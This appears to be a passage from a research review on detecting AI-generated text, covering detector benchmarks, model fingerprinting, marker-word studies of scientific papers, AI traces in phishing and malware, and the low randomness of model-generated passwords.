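The texts came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2, so a pair of small Llama models could recognise text from other companies' assistants. This suggests that different developers' tuning changes text in similar ways. But the result depends heavily on the pair. The Gemma 2 2B pair scored 77, slightly below Binoculars, and the Qwen2.5 1.5B pair scored 70. The method sums each text's score over its tokens, so the best threshold changes with the length of the text.

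GPTZero and Pangram are commercial detectors trained on texts labelled as human or machine. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Pangram's developers reduce false alarms through "hard-negative mining", or training on the human texts that are hardest for the detector to classify. GPTZero also uses how unpredictable the words are and how much this varies through the text.

A trained classifier can pick up any regularity in its examples, including ones nobody thought to look for, but these may not carry over to other models. Lee and colleagues tested an open classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers. Its AUROC was 0.998 on similar answers but 0.24 on stories by Claude 3 Opus. That is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and means the classifier usually rated the human stories as more machine-like than Claude's.

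### The same model before and after tuning

The most direct test of whether tuning makes text easier to detect is in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025). They ran Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero on text from the Llama 7B base model and from its SFT and RLHF versions, and found that the effect of tuning on detectability depended on the task.

| Task and detector | Base model | After SFT | After RLHF |
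|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The numbers are AUROCs. When the models followed instructions, both detectors improved at every stage of tuning. When the models answered questions, Fast-DetectGPT got steadily worse, and GPTZero improved after SFT but lost nearly all of that gain after RLHF.

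Each AUROC comes from 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. With samples that small, the margin of error is about ±0.05 for an AUROC of 0.84 and about ±0.07 for one of 0.68. The rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is close to the smallest difference the test can detect.

Length may explain part of the rise. SFT roughly tripled the average length and RLHF increased it further. Both detectors generally did better on longer texts, which provide more evidence even if the model's style hasn't changed. For example, when asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model wrote one short sentence recommending sandy soil, while the RLHF model wrote four sentences on drainage, acidity, compost, watering and sunlight.

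The human texts in the instruction test were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the models had followed everyday instructions, so a detector could separate the two groups partly by subject or tone. The models' preference data came from other language models that imitated human raters, so the test is weak evidence about tuning on real people's choices.

In the question-answering test, the human texts came from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people answer questions and vote on the answers. Xu and Zubiaga had trained the models on answers and votes from the same source. Tuning may have moved the models towards the human writing they were compared with, which could explain why it made their text harder for Fast-DetectGPT to recognise. In the instruction test, an OpenAI model wrote the SFT examples, and Xu and Zubiaga suggest that such examples teach machine habits. They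 didn't test this explanation by swapping the training data between the tasks. The Stack Exchange answers also contained code, which GPTZero handles less well.

Xu and Zubiaga attribute the better detection partly to lower diversity, but their measurements support this only weakly. The share of distinct word sequences in the instruction answers fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after RLHF, but the longer outputs would have lowered that share anyway. The average embedding similarity hardly changed, from 0.06 in the base model to 0.09 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. Values so close to zero also suggest that the comparison was mostly between answers to different requests, which is a poor measure of how much a model repeats itself on one request.

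Commercial detectors showed a wider gap in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), in which base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B continued human-written openings. GPTZero gave the base model's text an average human probability of 96.7% and the tuned model's text 30.3%. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%.

### Which model wrote it

Classifiers can also tell models apart, often more easily than they can tell models from people. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by guessing.

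They then removed different kinds of information from the texts and trained new classifiers on what was left. They did the same for the tuned and base versions of four small open models, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Five assistants | Four tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
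| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Word choice alone identifies a model most of the time. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often wrote "according to the text". Formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, was a strong clue for tuned models but a poor one for base models, which mostly write plain text. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on paraphrased texts too, so the paraphrase result doesn't show that a detector trained only on the original texts would still work after rewriting.

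The tuned models were easier to tell apart than their base models, but the tuned models answered chat requests while the base models continued web pages. Some of the nine-point gap may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

Two further experiments give better evidence that SFT shapes a model's fingerprint. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The fingerprint can therefore reveal the source of the fine-tuning data instead of the company that released the model.

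Models can be told apart even though rival assistants gave the same answers in the surveys, partly because they can express the same ideas in different words and layouts. But a model can be identifiable even from one-word answers, where style plays no part. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used the prompts from the one-word census to tell 94 models apart. With one answer to each of forty questions, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

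The method works because a model's departures from its usual answer are also repetitive. Suppose two models are asked to name a tree. Both answer "oak" 90% of the time, but the rest of the time one answers "pine" and the other "maple". Only the rarer answers, "pine" and "maple", identify the model. If the models differ in this way on forty questions, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of the forty answers will identify the model, even though the two models usually give the same answer.

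Parikh scores each candidate model *m* by adding up, over all the questions,

$$\ln\frac{n_m+0.1}{N_m+0.1V}$$

Here $n_m$ is how often the model gave that answer in earlier samples, $N_m$ is the number of earlier samples for the question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers across all models. The 0.1 stops a single unseen answer from ruling a model out. Asked to name a smell, most models say "lavender", but some say "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. If one model said "petrichor" in all six earlier samples, another never did, and *V* is 20, a new "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. Much of the information comes from answers a model gives only occasionally. On a slightly smaller set of questions, the full score was right 92% of the time, compared with 76% for matching answers against each model's favourites alone.

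Low diversity within a model makes its fingerprint stable. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten simple tasks, such as picking a random number or colour, in four languages. The median entropy was one bit, equivalent to choosing evenly between two answers. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47. If every model had chosen uniformly, as instructed, their answers could not have been used to tell them apart.

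Bruckner used these answers to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The method compares the distribution of the service's answers with a trusted sample and accepts the claim if the two are close enough. When the threshold was set to make the rates of false rejection and false acceptance equal, both were 7.3%. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) used a single longer answer, a list of 294 integers, to identify which of 51 models had written it, with 92.7% accuracy.

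Such checks have already found substitutions. Parikh tested 96 services that sell access to open models and found that 92 matched the model they claimed to run. One that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. The method is less reliable when a service gives the model hidden instructions. Telling the model that it was "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points in tests with up to 31 questions.

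A defender who finds a suspicious text usually can't do any of this, because it requires questioning the model itself. Sun and colleagues' classifier works on ordinary answers, but it must choose from a fixed list of models. When they left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A confident match may therefore mean only that the real source wasn't on the list. None of these classifiers had the option of labelling a text as written by a person.

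### Independent tests of commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, at least in passages of a few hundred words or more. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested which detectors could stay below a fixed limit on false alarms. Only Pangram could keep its rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPTZero and Originality.ai kept their rates to about 1% or less on longer texts. An open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human texts in some categories, according to a 2025 brief of the same title from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. All three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school.

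Tests with newer models give similar results. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, which 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists published before 2022. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how many human texts each product flagged.

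| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | not tested | not tested |

A detector that makes no errors in a small sample may still have a nonzero error rate. With a true false alarm rate of 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of Epoch AI's 495 passages. With 200 texts, a detector with a 1.5% rate would have the same chance. The 5,000 abstracts give a tighter limit of about 0.1% on Pangram's false alarm rate, but only for scientific abstracts. The benchmark texts in *Synthetic Sources?* were public, so detector companies may have used them in training.

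Machine text is easy to catch when the user doesn't try to disguise it. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from short requests. The detector Pangram missed none of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in that style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, and all three detectors missed about a quarter or more of them.

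This fits the idea that detectors rely on an assistant's default style. A few examples in the prompt moved some of the text away from that style without any change to the model. But Epoch AI didn't measure whether the imitations were more varied, and they could have evaded detection by closely resembling one author.

The results also depend on what counts as a flag. Some detectors label a text "mixed" if it seems part human and part machine. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT and found that the detectors labelled very few of them "AI". When "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted as flags, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold.

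Detectors with near-perfect scores on test collections can still disagree about published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors by running GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

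### When a new model arrives

A detector that relies on patterns models repeat can go out of date within one release. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts of scientific papers. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. When tested on rewrites by the same model they were trained on, the detectors caught a median of 99.9%.

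Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 later models. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse Glimmer, Meta's model for users' own devices, at 3.8%. Pangram also missed most of Muse Glimmer's rewrites. Four free detectors that hadn't been trained on these abstracts, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by every model. Rewriting is a hard test because the facts and much of the structure still come from a human author.

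Because different companies' models write similarly, a detector trained on one can recognise rewrites by another, but only within a generation. A detector trained on rewrites by a late 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of those by Meta's Llama 3.3. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, which is from the same company. Detectors trained on new models also failed on old ones. The more two models' rewrites differed in vocabulary, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). The detectors had largely learned the words typical of a particular generation.

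Training on every available model doesn't fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98% of each model's rewrites on average, but together the detectors also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on examples from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse Glimmer's rewrites. When they adjusted the 23 detectors together to match that false alarm rate, the combination still missed one in six.

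### What a flag means

A low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. That also depends on how many of the texts come from AI. If π is that share, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones, and an institution checks 10,000 texts.

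| | 10% of texts are AI | 1% of texts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |

A flag from the same detector is strong evidence in the first case but correct only about half the time in the second. If the detector still caught 90% of AI texts, 98% of flags in the second case would be correct at the 0.02% false alarm rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram. Only 19% would be correct at the rate of nearly 4% that Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai.

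If a detector catches less of a new model's text, a larger share of its flags will be wrong, even if it flags no more human texts than before. For example, a detector might check 10,000 texts, 10% of them written by a model it catches only 3.8% of the time. If it also flags 1% of the human texts, it will flag 38 AI texts and 90 human ones, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong.

Checking a second text by the same writer can help a great deal. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, and 1% of writers use AI for everything, then 99% of writers flagged on both texts would be AI users, provided the detector's errors were independent. They may not be, since someone whose natural style resembles an assistant's could be flagged on every text. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, although fiction made up only a third of the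 passages. A second flag would add little evidence against a novelist whose natural style resembles what that detector flags.

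## Field observations: traces of AI in papers, phishing and malware

Word counts in large collections of text are good evidence that many writers now use AI, but they rarely show which writers do. Security teams have also found traces of language models in phishing files and malware, though other signals usually exposed those attacks. In the field, researchers usually have to infer who or what wrote a text, which they already knew in the detection experiments.

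### Counting surplus words

An excess-word study predicts how common a word should be from its frequency in earlier years, and treats any surplus as a sign of AI use. This works only because assistants favour the same words across many papers. If they favoured different words in each paper, no single word would become much more common.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) modelled their method on studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they extended a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies to predict its frequency in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual figure. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts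 as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

New research topics also make some words more common than expected. During the pandemic, nearly all of these surplus words concerned subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all were style words, such as "underscores", and a new disease or method would not explain their sudden rise. Two thirds of the 379 style words were verbs.

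Kobak and colleagues estimated how many abstracts had been processed with AI by counting those that contained at least one word from a list. With a list of 291 rarer words, the share of such abstracts was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. With a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", it was 13.4 points higher. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

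This is a minimum for two reasons. Some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the words, and others contain a word that their authors would have used anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for the second reason. Let *q* be the share of texts that contain a marker word, *h* the share expected without AI, *a* the share among AI-assisted texts, and β the proportion of texts that had AI help. Then

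$$q=(1-\beta)h+\beta a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{q-h}{a-h}\ge\frac{q-h}{1-h}$$

The inequality holds because *a* can't exceed 1. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The surplus is 17 points, but the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for the word list that gave the highest minimum share of AI-assisted texts. Nearly every such text should contain at least one word from that list, so they treat the result as an estimate of the true share. They applied the method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

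| Study | Texts | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Abstracts | at least 13.5% | – | – |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A single edited paragraph can be enough to count a paper toward the 89%, so the figure doesn't mean that AI wrote most of the text. Among random 255-word passages, the December 2025 figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

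The estimate also depends heavily on the predicted frequency of markers without AI, which nobody can observe after 2022. With one of their word lists, 95% of papers in 2025 contained a marker. If the expected share without AI was 84%, about 69% of papers had AI help, close to the 68% that Holzwarth and colleagues report. If it was 90%, the estimate falls to 50%.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers to estimate the share written with a model's help. The estimate depended heavily on how they extended the pre-2020 trend in the use of these words. Their main estimate for 2025 was 54%, but the two other ways of extending the trend raised it to as high as 80%. Varying their other assumptions never brought it below 36%. Only 0.81% of that year's papers disclosed any use of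 a model.

### News in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found marker words by experiment rather than by searching published text for unusually frequent words. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, continued the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021. Juzek then compared the model's words with those in the original second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with that meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

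Juzek then tracked how often published news used the twenty words that the model most overused in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. Words that the model and human writers had used about equally often became 4.5% less common. In ten languages with records back to 2012, the rise after 2022 was larger than earlier shifts.

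The news results are weaker evidence of AI use than the surplus in scientific abstracts. The news collection doesn't record where each sentence came from, so a change in the mix of websites could also change how often the words appear. Results varied by language, from a 33% fall in Persian to an 89% rise in Romanian. The markers also depend partly on the model. Juzek's English rankings for GPT correlated at 0.85 with those for Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with those for Google's Gemini.

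### A share of papers is not a verdict on one

A surplus shows how many extra texts contain a word, but not which ones. In the example of "these", 33 of every 50 abstracts that contained the word would have been expected to contain it without AI, so a journal that rejected all 50 would mostly be rejecting abstracts for ordinary use of the word.

Rare words are better evidence about a single text. Since "delves" was 28 times as common as predicted, the earlier trend explains only about one in 28 of the abstracts that used it. But most AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word, and some authors have always used it. Others may have picked it up from reading AI-edited papers. Kobak and colleagues think this effect is small, but their method can't separate it from direct use of a model.

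Suspicion based on marker words would also fall more heavily on non-native English speakers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority had AI help, compared with 37% from countries with such a majority. Many authors in the first group may have used a model only to correct their English. Native speakers may also be better at removing a model's odd word choices, which would make their use harder to detect. Juzek warns against using marker words to screen authors.

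A detector that scores one text at a time can miss a change that is clear from word frequencies across many texts. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) ran the Binoculars detector on a thousand real abstracts from each year between 2018 and 2025. The average score did not differ over time, although the frequencies of the models' favourite words had changed sharply.

### How marker words lose their value

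Writers can avoid a word once it becomes known as a sign of AI, and new models can stop overusing it. Geng and Trotta counted words in 1.3 million abstracts posted to arXiv, a server for research papers, between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to appear less often in April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly identified them as words ChatGPT overuses. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracted less attention, continued to become more common.

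Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that, so authors were probably deleting the words or asking the model for different ones. When they just told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four marker words while revising abstracts, it used them less, though it didn't drop them completely.

New models can weaken a marker even if writers do nothing to avoid it. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, no one removed suspicious words from the models' rewrites, yet a simple word-frequency detector failed on some new model generations.

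AI use can seem to fall when marker words become less common in AI-assisted papers. Suppose 40% of papers have AI help and use a set of these words three times as often as other papers. The words will be 80% more common overall than they would be without AI. If newer models use them only twice as often, the excess drops to 40%, even though just as many authors use AI. Saad and Ting found that the extra use of marker words in AI-assisted astronomy papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026. They measured it separately in 392 papers whose authors disclosed AI use, so that this decline wouldn't lower their estimate of how many authors use AI.

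Some markers have lasted. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) finds that, across 1.8 million articles, 31 marker words appeared 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted, while control words appeared 16% less often. Another 40 words, chosen before the period used to test them, appeared 156% more often than predicted. Researchers can therefore find new markers as old ones fade, at least for measuring whole collections.

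Measures that don't depend on particular words may stay useful longer. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) finds that many proposed markers work only for certain models or kinds of text, but that vocabulary richness is a more consistent signal.

### Microsoft's phishing file

On August 18, 2025, Microsoft detected a small phishing campaign aimed mainly at organisations in the United States. In an analysis published that September, Microsoft reported that the attackers had taken over a small business's email account and sent messages that looked like file-sharing notices. The attachment was named to look like a six-page PDF, but it was an SVG file, an image format that can also contain program code. Opening it sent the victim to a web page with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Microsoft expected a fake sign-in page to follow.

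The attackers had put an invisible business dashboard in the file, with chart bars and month labels. Another hidden element held a long string of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares". A script converted sequences of these words into characters to rebuild the instructions that redirected the victim's browser.

This unusual disguise made Microsoft's analysts suspect that the attackers had used AI. They asked Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security work, whether a language model had written the code. It judged this highly likely and gave five reasons:

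- The names of functions and variables were long and descriptive, with random characters at the end, as in "processBusinessMetricsf43e08".
- The code was over-engineered and repeated similar blocks of logic.
- The comments were generic and formal, such as "Advanced business intelligence data processor".
- The method of hiding the instructions was thorough but formulaic.
- The file included technically correct XML elements that the attack didn't need.

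These traits make AI authorship plausible but don't prove it. The attackers were imitating business software, so formal comments and names about "metrics" could be part of the disguise. Programs that scramble code can also add random characters to names. Microsoft presents no prompt, chat log or account record linking the file to a model. It also gives no error rate for Security Copilot's judgement, so readers can't tell how often the tool mistakes human-written code for AI-written code.

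Microsoft's email filter blocked the campaign using other evidence. The sender and the visible recipient had the same address, while the real targets were in the blind-copy field. The attachment was an SVG file disguised as a PDF, and it contained obfuscated code. It led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing, where the site tracked visitors and collected details of their browsers. Microsoft says the attackers' use of AI affected none of these signals. It also suggests that verbose names and redundant logic could become useful signals. To rely on them, a defender would need to know how often they appear in harmless files.

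### How analysts infer that AI wrote malware

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in late 2025. Attributing a particular program to AI is harder than showing that attackers use it, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

Analysts who suspect that AI wrote a piece of malware usually look first at its coding style. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a script that gave a ransomware group access to a server for more than a week in early 2026. It had extensive comments, careful error handling, clearly named variables and an unused function. A comment called the script "polymorphic", but it couldn't change its own code. IBM concluded that a language model had very probably written it, but couldn't identify the model and gave no error rate. Careful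 programmers also write comments and handle errors, so the false description and the unused function are stronger evidence. An IBM analyst told IT Brew (2026) that the script's mediocre quality was "likely temporary", so even these clues may disappear.

Leftovers from a conversation with a model are stronger evidence. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes a script that an intruder used to map an organisation's network. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which suggested that the intruder had kept pasting errors into a chatbot until the code worked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, the script also contained a placeholder server name that the intruder had forgotten to replace, and five ways of finding a machine where a human programmer would have chosen one.

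File names can also point to a model, but anyone can choose them. Arctic Wolf, another security company, reviewed a subset of malware samples by hand and found that more than half had names beginning with "deepseek_". It took this as a sign that attackers were copying code from DeepSeek, the Chinese model, and keeping the exported file names. But some criminals put AI brands in file names only to attract victims. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the threat-intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, describes cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the name.

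Unit 42 also considered speed a sign of AI assistance, after finding seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware compiled within six days. A programmer making small changes could work that fast without AI. Unit 42 notes that other researchers had also judged FunkSec to be partly AI-written, but gives no error rate for that judgement.

The best evidence comes from an attacker's own working files. VoidLink is a sophisticated toolkit for attacking Linux systems, and Check Point Research (2026) at first thought that several people had built it over months. Then the developer accidentally exposed internal files, including plans and source code. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes from them that AI wrote almost all of the code, probably under one person's direction. SC Media reports that the files came from the AI assistant in TRAE, a programming tool, and surfaced through an open directory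 on the attacker's server. Experienced analysts had misjudged both the team's size and the development time when they had only the finished code.

Such evidence is rare, and analysts may learn less from compiled programs than from scripts. Scripts keep their comments and variable names, but programmers usually compile larger programs into machine code, which discards most of them. IBM expects AI authorship to be much harder to recognise in compiled files. The reported cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers who left readable scripts behind.

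### AI origin is not evidence of malice

Legitimate programmers use the same models as attackers. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that a February 2024 search of public code on GitHub found 82,413 files with comments crediting an AI tool. Most programmers don't leave such a comment, so the number of public files containing AI-generated code was probably much higher.

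Suppose one in every 1,000 scripts on a company's network is malicious, and AI wrote 60% of the malicious scripts and 40% of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of AI code would then flag about 400 scripts in every 1,000, and only 0.15% of the flagged scripts would be malicious, compared with 0.1% of all scripts. Knowing that AI wrote a script would hardly help the company find malicious scripts. It would help more on a server where nobody has a legitimate reason to run new scripts, but any new script there would be suspicious anyway.

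A program's actions are usually more informative than traces of AI in its code. In Huntress's case, the script collected lists of users, computers and groups from the network's central directory and saved them to spreadsheets. Security Affairs' *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware* points out that these actions look the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Unit 42's data support this approach, with some limits. The company searched its customers' records for 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including AI branding, and found only twelve on customers' computers. Its products raised alerts for all twelve using ordinary methods, such as watching how a program behaves. But the search covered only exact copies of known files, so it would miss the slightly different versions that a model can easily produce for each attack. The records also end in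 June 2025, more than a year before the report.

Antivirus engines can miss AI-written malware. *MalGEN* (2025) generated malware with several models and submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 75 antivirus engines. Between 43% and 48% of each model's samples triggered no engine, so whatever habits the models shared were not enough for the engines to detect those samples. This doesn't show that AI made the malware harder to detect, because new malware written by people can also evade these engines.

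### One model or one attacker

Investigators often link attacks by similarities in the malware, assuming that similar code comes from the same developer. That assumption is less reliable when many developers use the same model. Suppose five coding habits each appear in 10% of human-written scripts, independently of one another. The chance that an unrelated script has all five is one in 100,000, so a match would be strong evidence of a common author. But if a popular model adds each habit to 80% of its scripts, again independently, an unrelated developer's script generated with that model has a 33% chance of having all five.

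IBM expects this problem to grow, because attackers can now produce similar tools with little effort. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake, because one attacker can have a model rewrite a tool for every victim, which makes related attacks look separate. To link attacks reliably, investigators need traits that a model wouldn't supply to everyone, such as a particular server address or an unusual project name. IBM tied the AI-written script it had examined to a known ransomware group because the intruder had installed it through a backdoor that the group already used.

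## Security tests: repeated passwords and package names in generated code

Repetition in generated code can help both defenders and attackers. If a model gives many users the same password, a security team can search for and replace it, but an attacker can also try it first. Models also invent software package names, and if many developers receive the same one, an attacker can register it in advance. This repetition is easier to measure than similarity in writing style, because two passwords or package names either match or don't.

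### Fifty requests for a password

In the best-known test, published in February 2026 as *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, each in a new conversation at temperature 0.7. The passwords looked strong, with a mix of uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols, but only 30 of the 50 were distinct, and one appeared 18 times.

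Even the different passwords had a lot in common. Twenty-six of the 50 began with a capital G, and all 26 had the same first eight characters. No password repeated a character, possibly because repeated characters look less random. A random 16-character password drawn from the 70 characters Irregular assumed would contain a repeat about 84% of the time.

Two other models rarely repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed similar patterns. Of 50 passwords from GPT-5.2, 44 began with "v", and of 50 from Gemini 3 Flash, 41 began with "k" or "K".

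### Why the most common password matters most

Security engineers measure password strength in bits of Shannon entropy. A password with *n* bits is as unpredictable as one chosen uniformly at random from $2^n$ possibilities. Sixteen random characters from a set of 70 have $16\times\log_2 70$, or about 98 bits. Popular strength calculators gave one of Claude's passwords a similar score because they based the score on its mix of characters and had no data on how often the model produced it.

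Irregular's own estimates were far lower.

| Model | Length | If truly random | Irregular's estimate | Equally likely passwords at that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 characters | 98 bits | 27 bits | 134 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 characters | over 120 bits | 20 bits | 1 million |

Irregular arrived at an estimate of 27 bits for Claude by measuring how varied the characters were at each position in the 50 passwords and adding up the results. This method treats the characters as independent, although every password that started with a capital G had the same next seven characters. The estimate is therefore probably much too high. It corresponds to 134 million equally likely passwords, and with that many, the chance of even one repeat in 50 attempts would have been about 1 in 110,000.

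Irregular based its 20-bit estimate for GPT-5.2 on the probabilities the model assigned to each character. The estimate is rough because the probabilities came from a single response and Irregular could see only the five most likely options at each step.

An average can also hide the greatest danger, which is a very common password. Min-entropy measures only that:

$$H_{\min}=-\log_2 p_{\max}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most common password. At 36%, the min-entropy is about 1.5 bits, and a single guess of that password would be right more than a third of the time.

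Suppose a generator gives one fixed password 36% of the time and a truly random 16-character password the rest of the time. One guess would open 36% of the accounts that use its passwords, even though its Shannon entropy is about 64 bits, which sounds safe. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong attempts, which stops an attacker who needs a million guesses but not one who needs only one or two. In Irregular's test, the four most common passwords made up 48% of Claude's answers.

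With only 50 passwords, the true share of the most common one could plausibly be from 24% to 50%, or a min-entropy of 2.1 to 1.0 bits. The test also used only one prompt. Irregular, as a security company, has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but it printed all the passwords, so anyone can recount them.

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords, later collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, the lowest share of any model. The share was between 50% and 60% for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, while the GPT-5 models never repeated a password. Unique passwords can still be predictable, however. Llama 3.3 70B used the same six-character fragment in 96% of its passwords.

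Claude's most common passwords differed between the two tests. In GitGuardian's sample, passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lowercase letter, while 60% of those in Irregular's began with a capital. Different prompts or settings may explain this. The 36% figure therefore applies to Irregular's setup, and a different prompt may make another password the most common.

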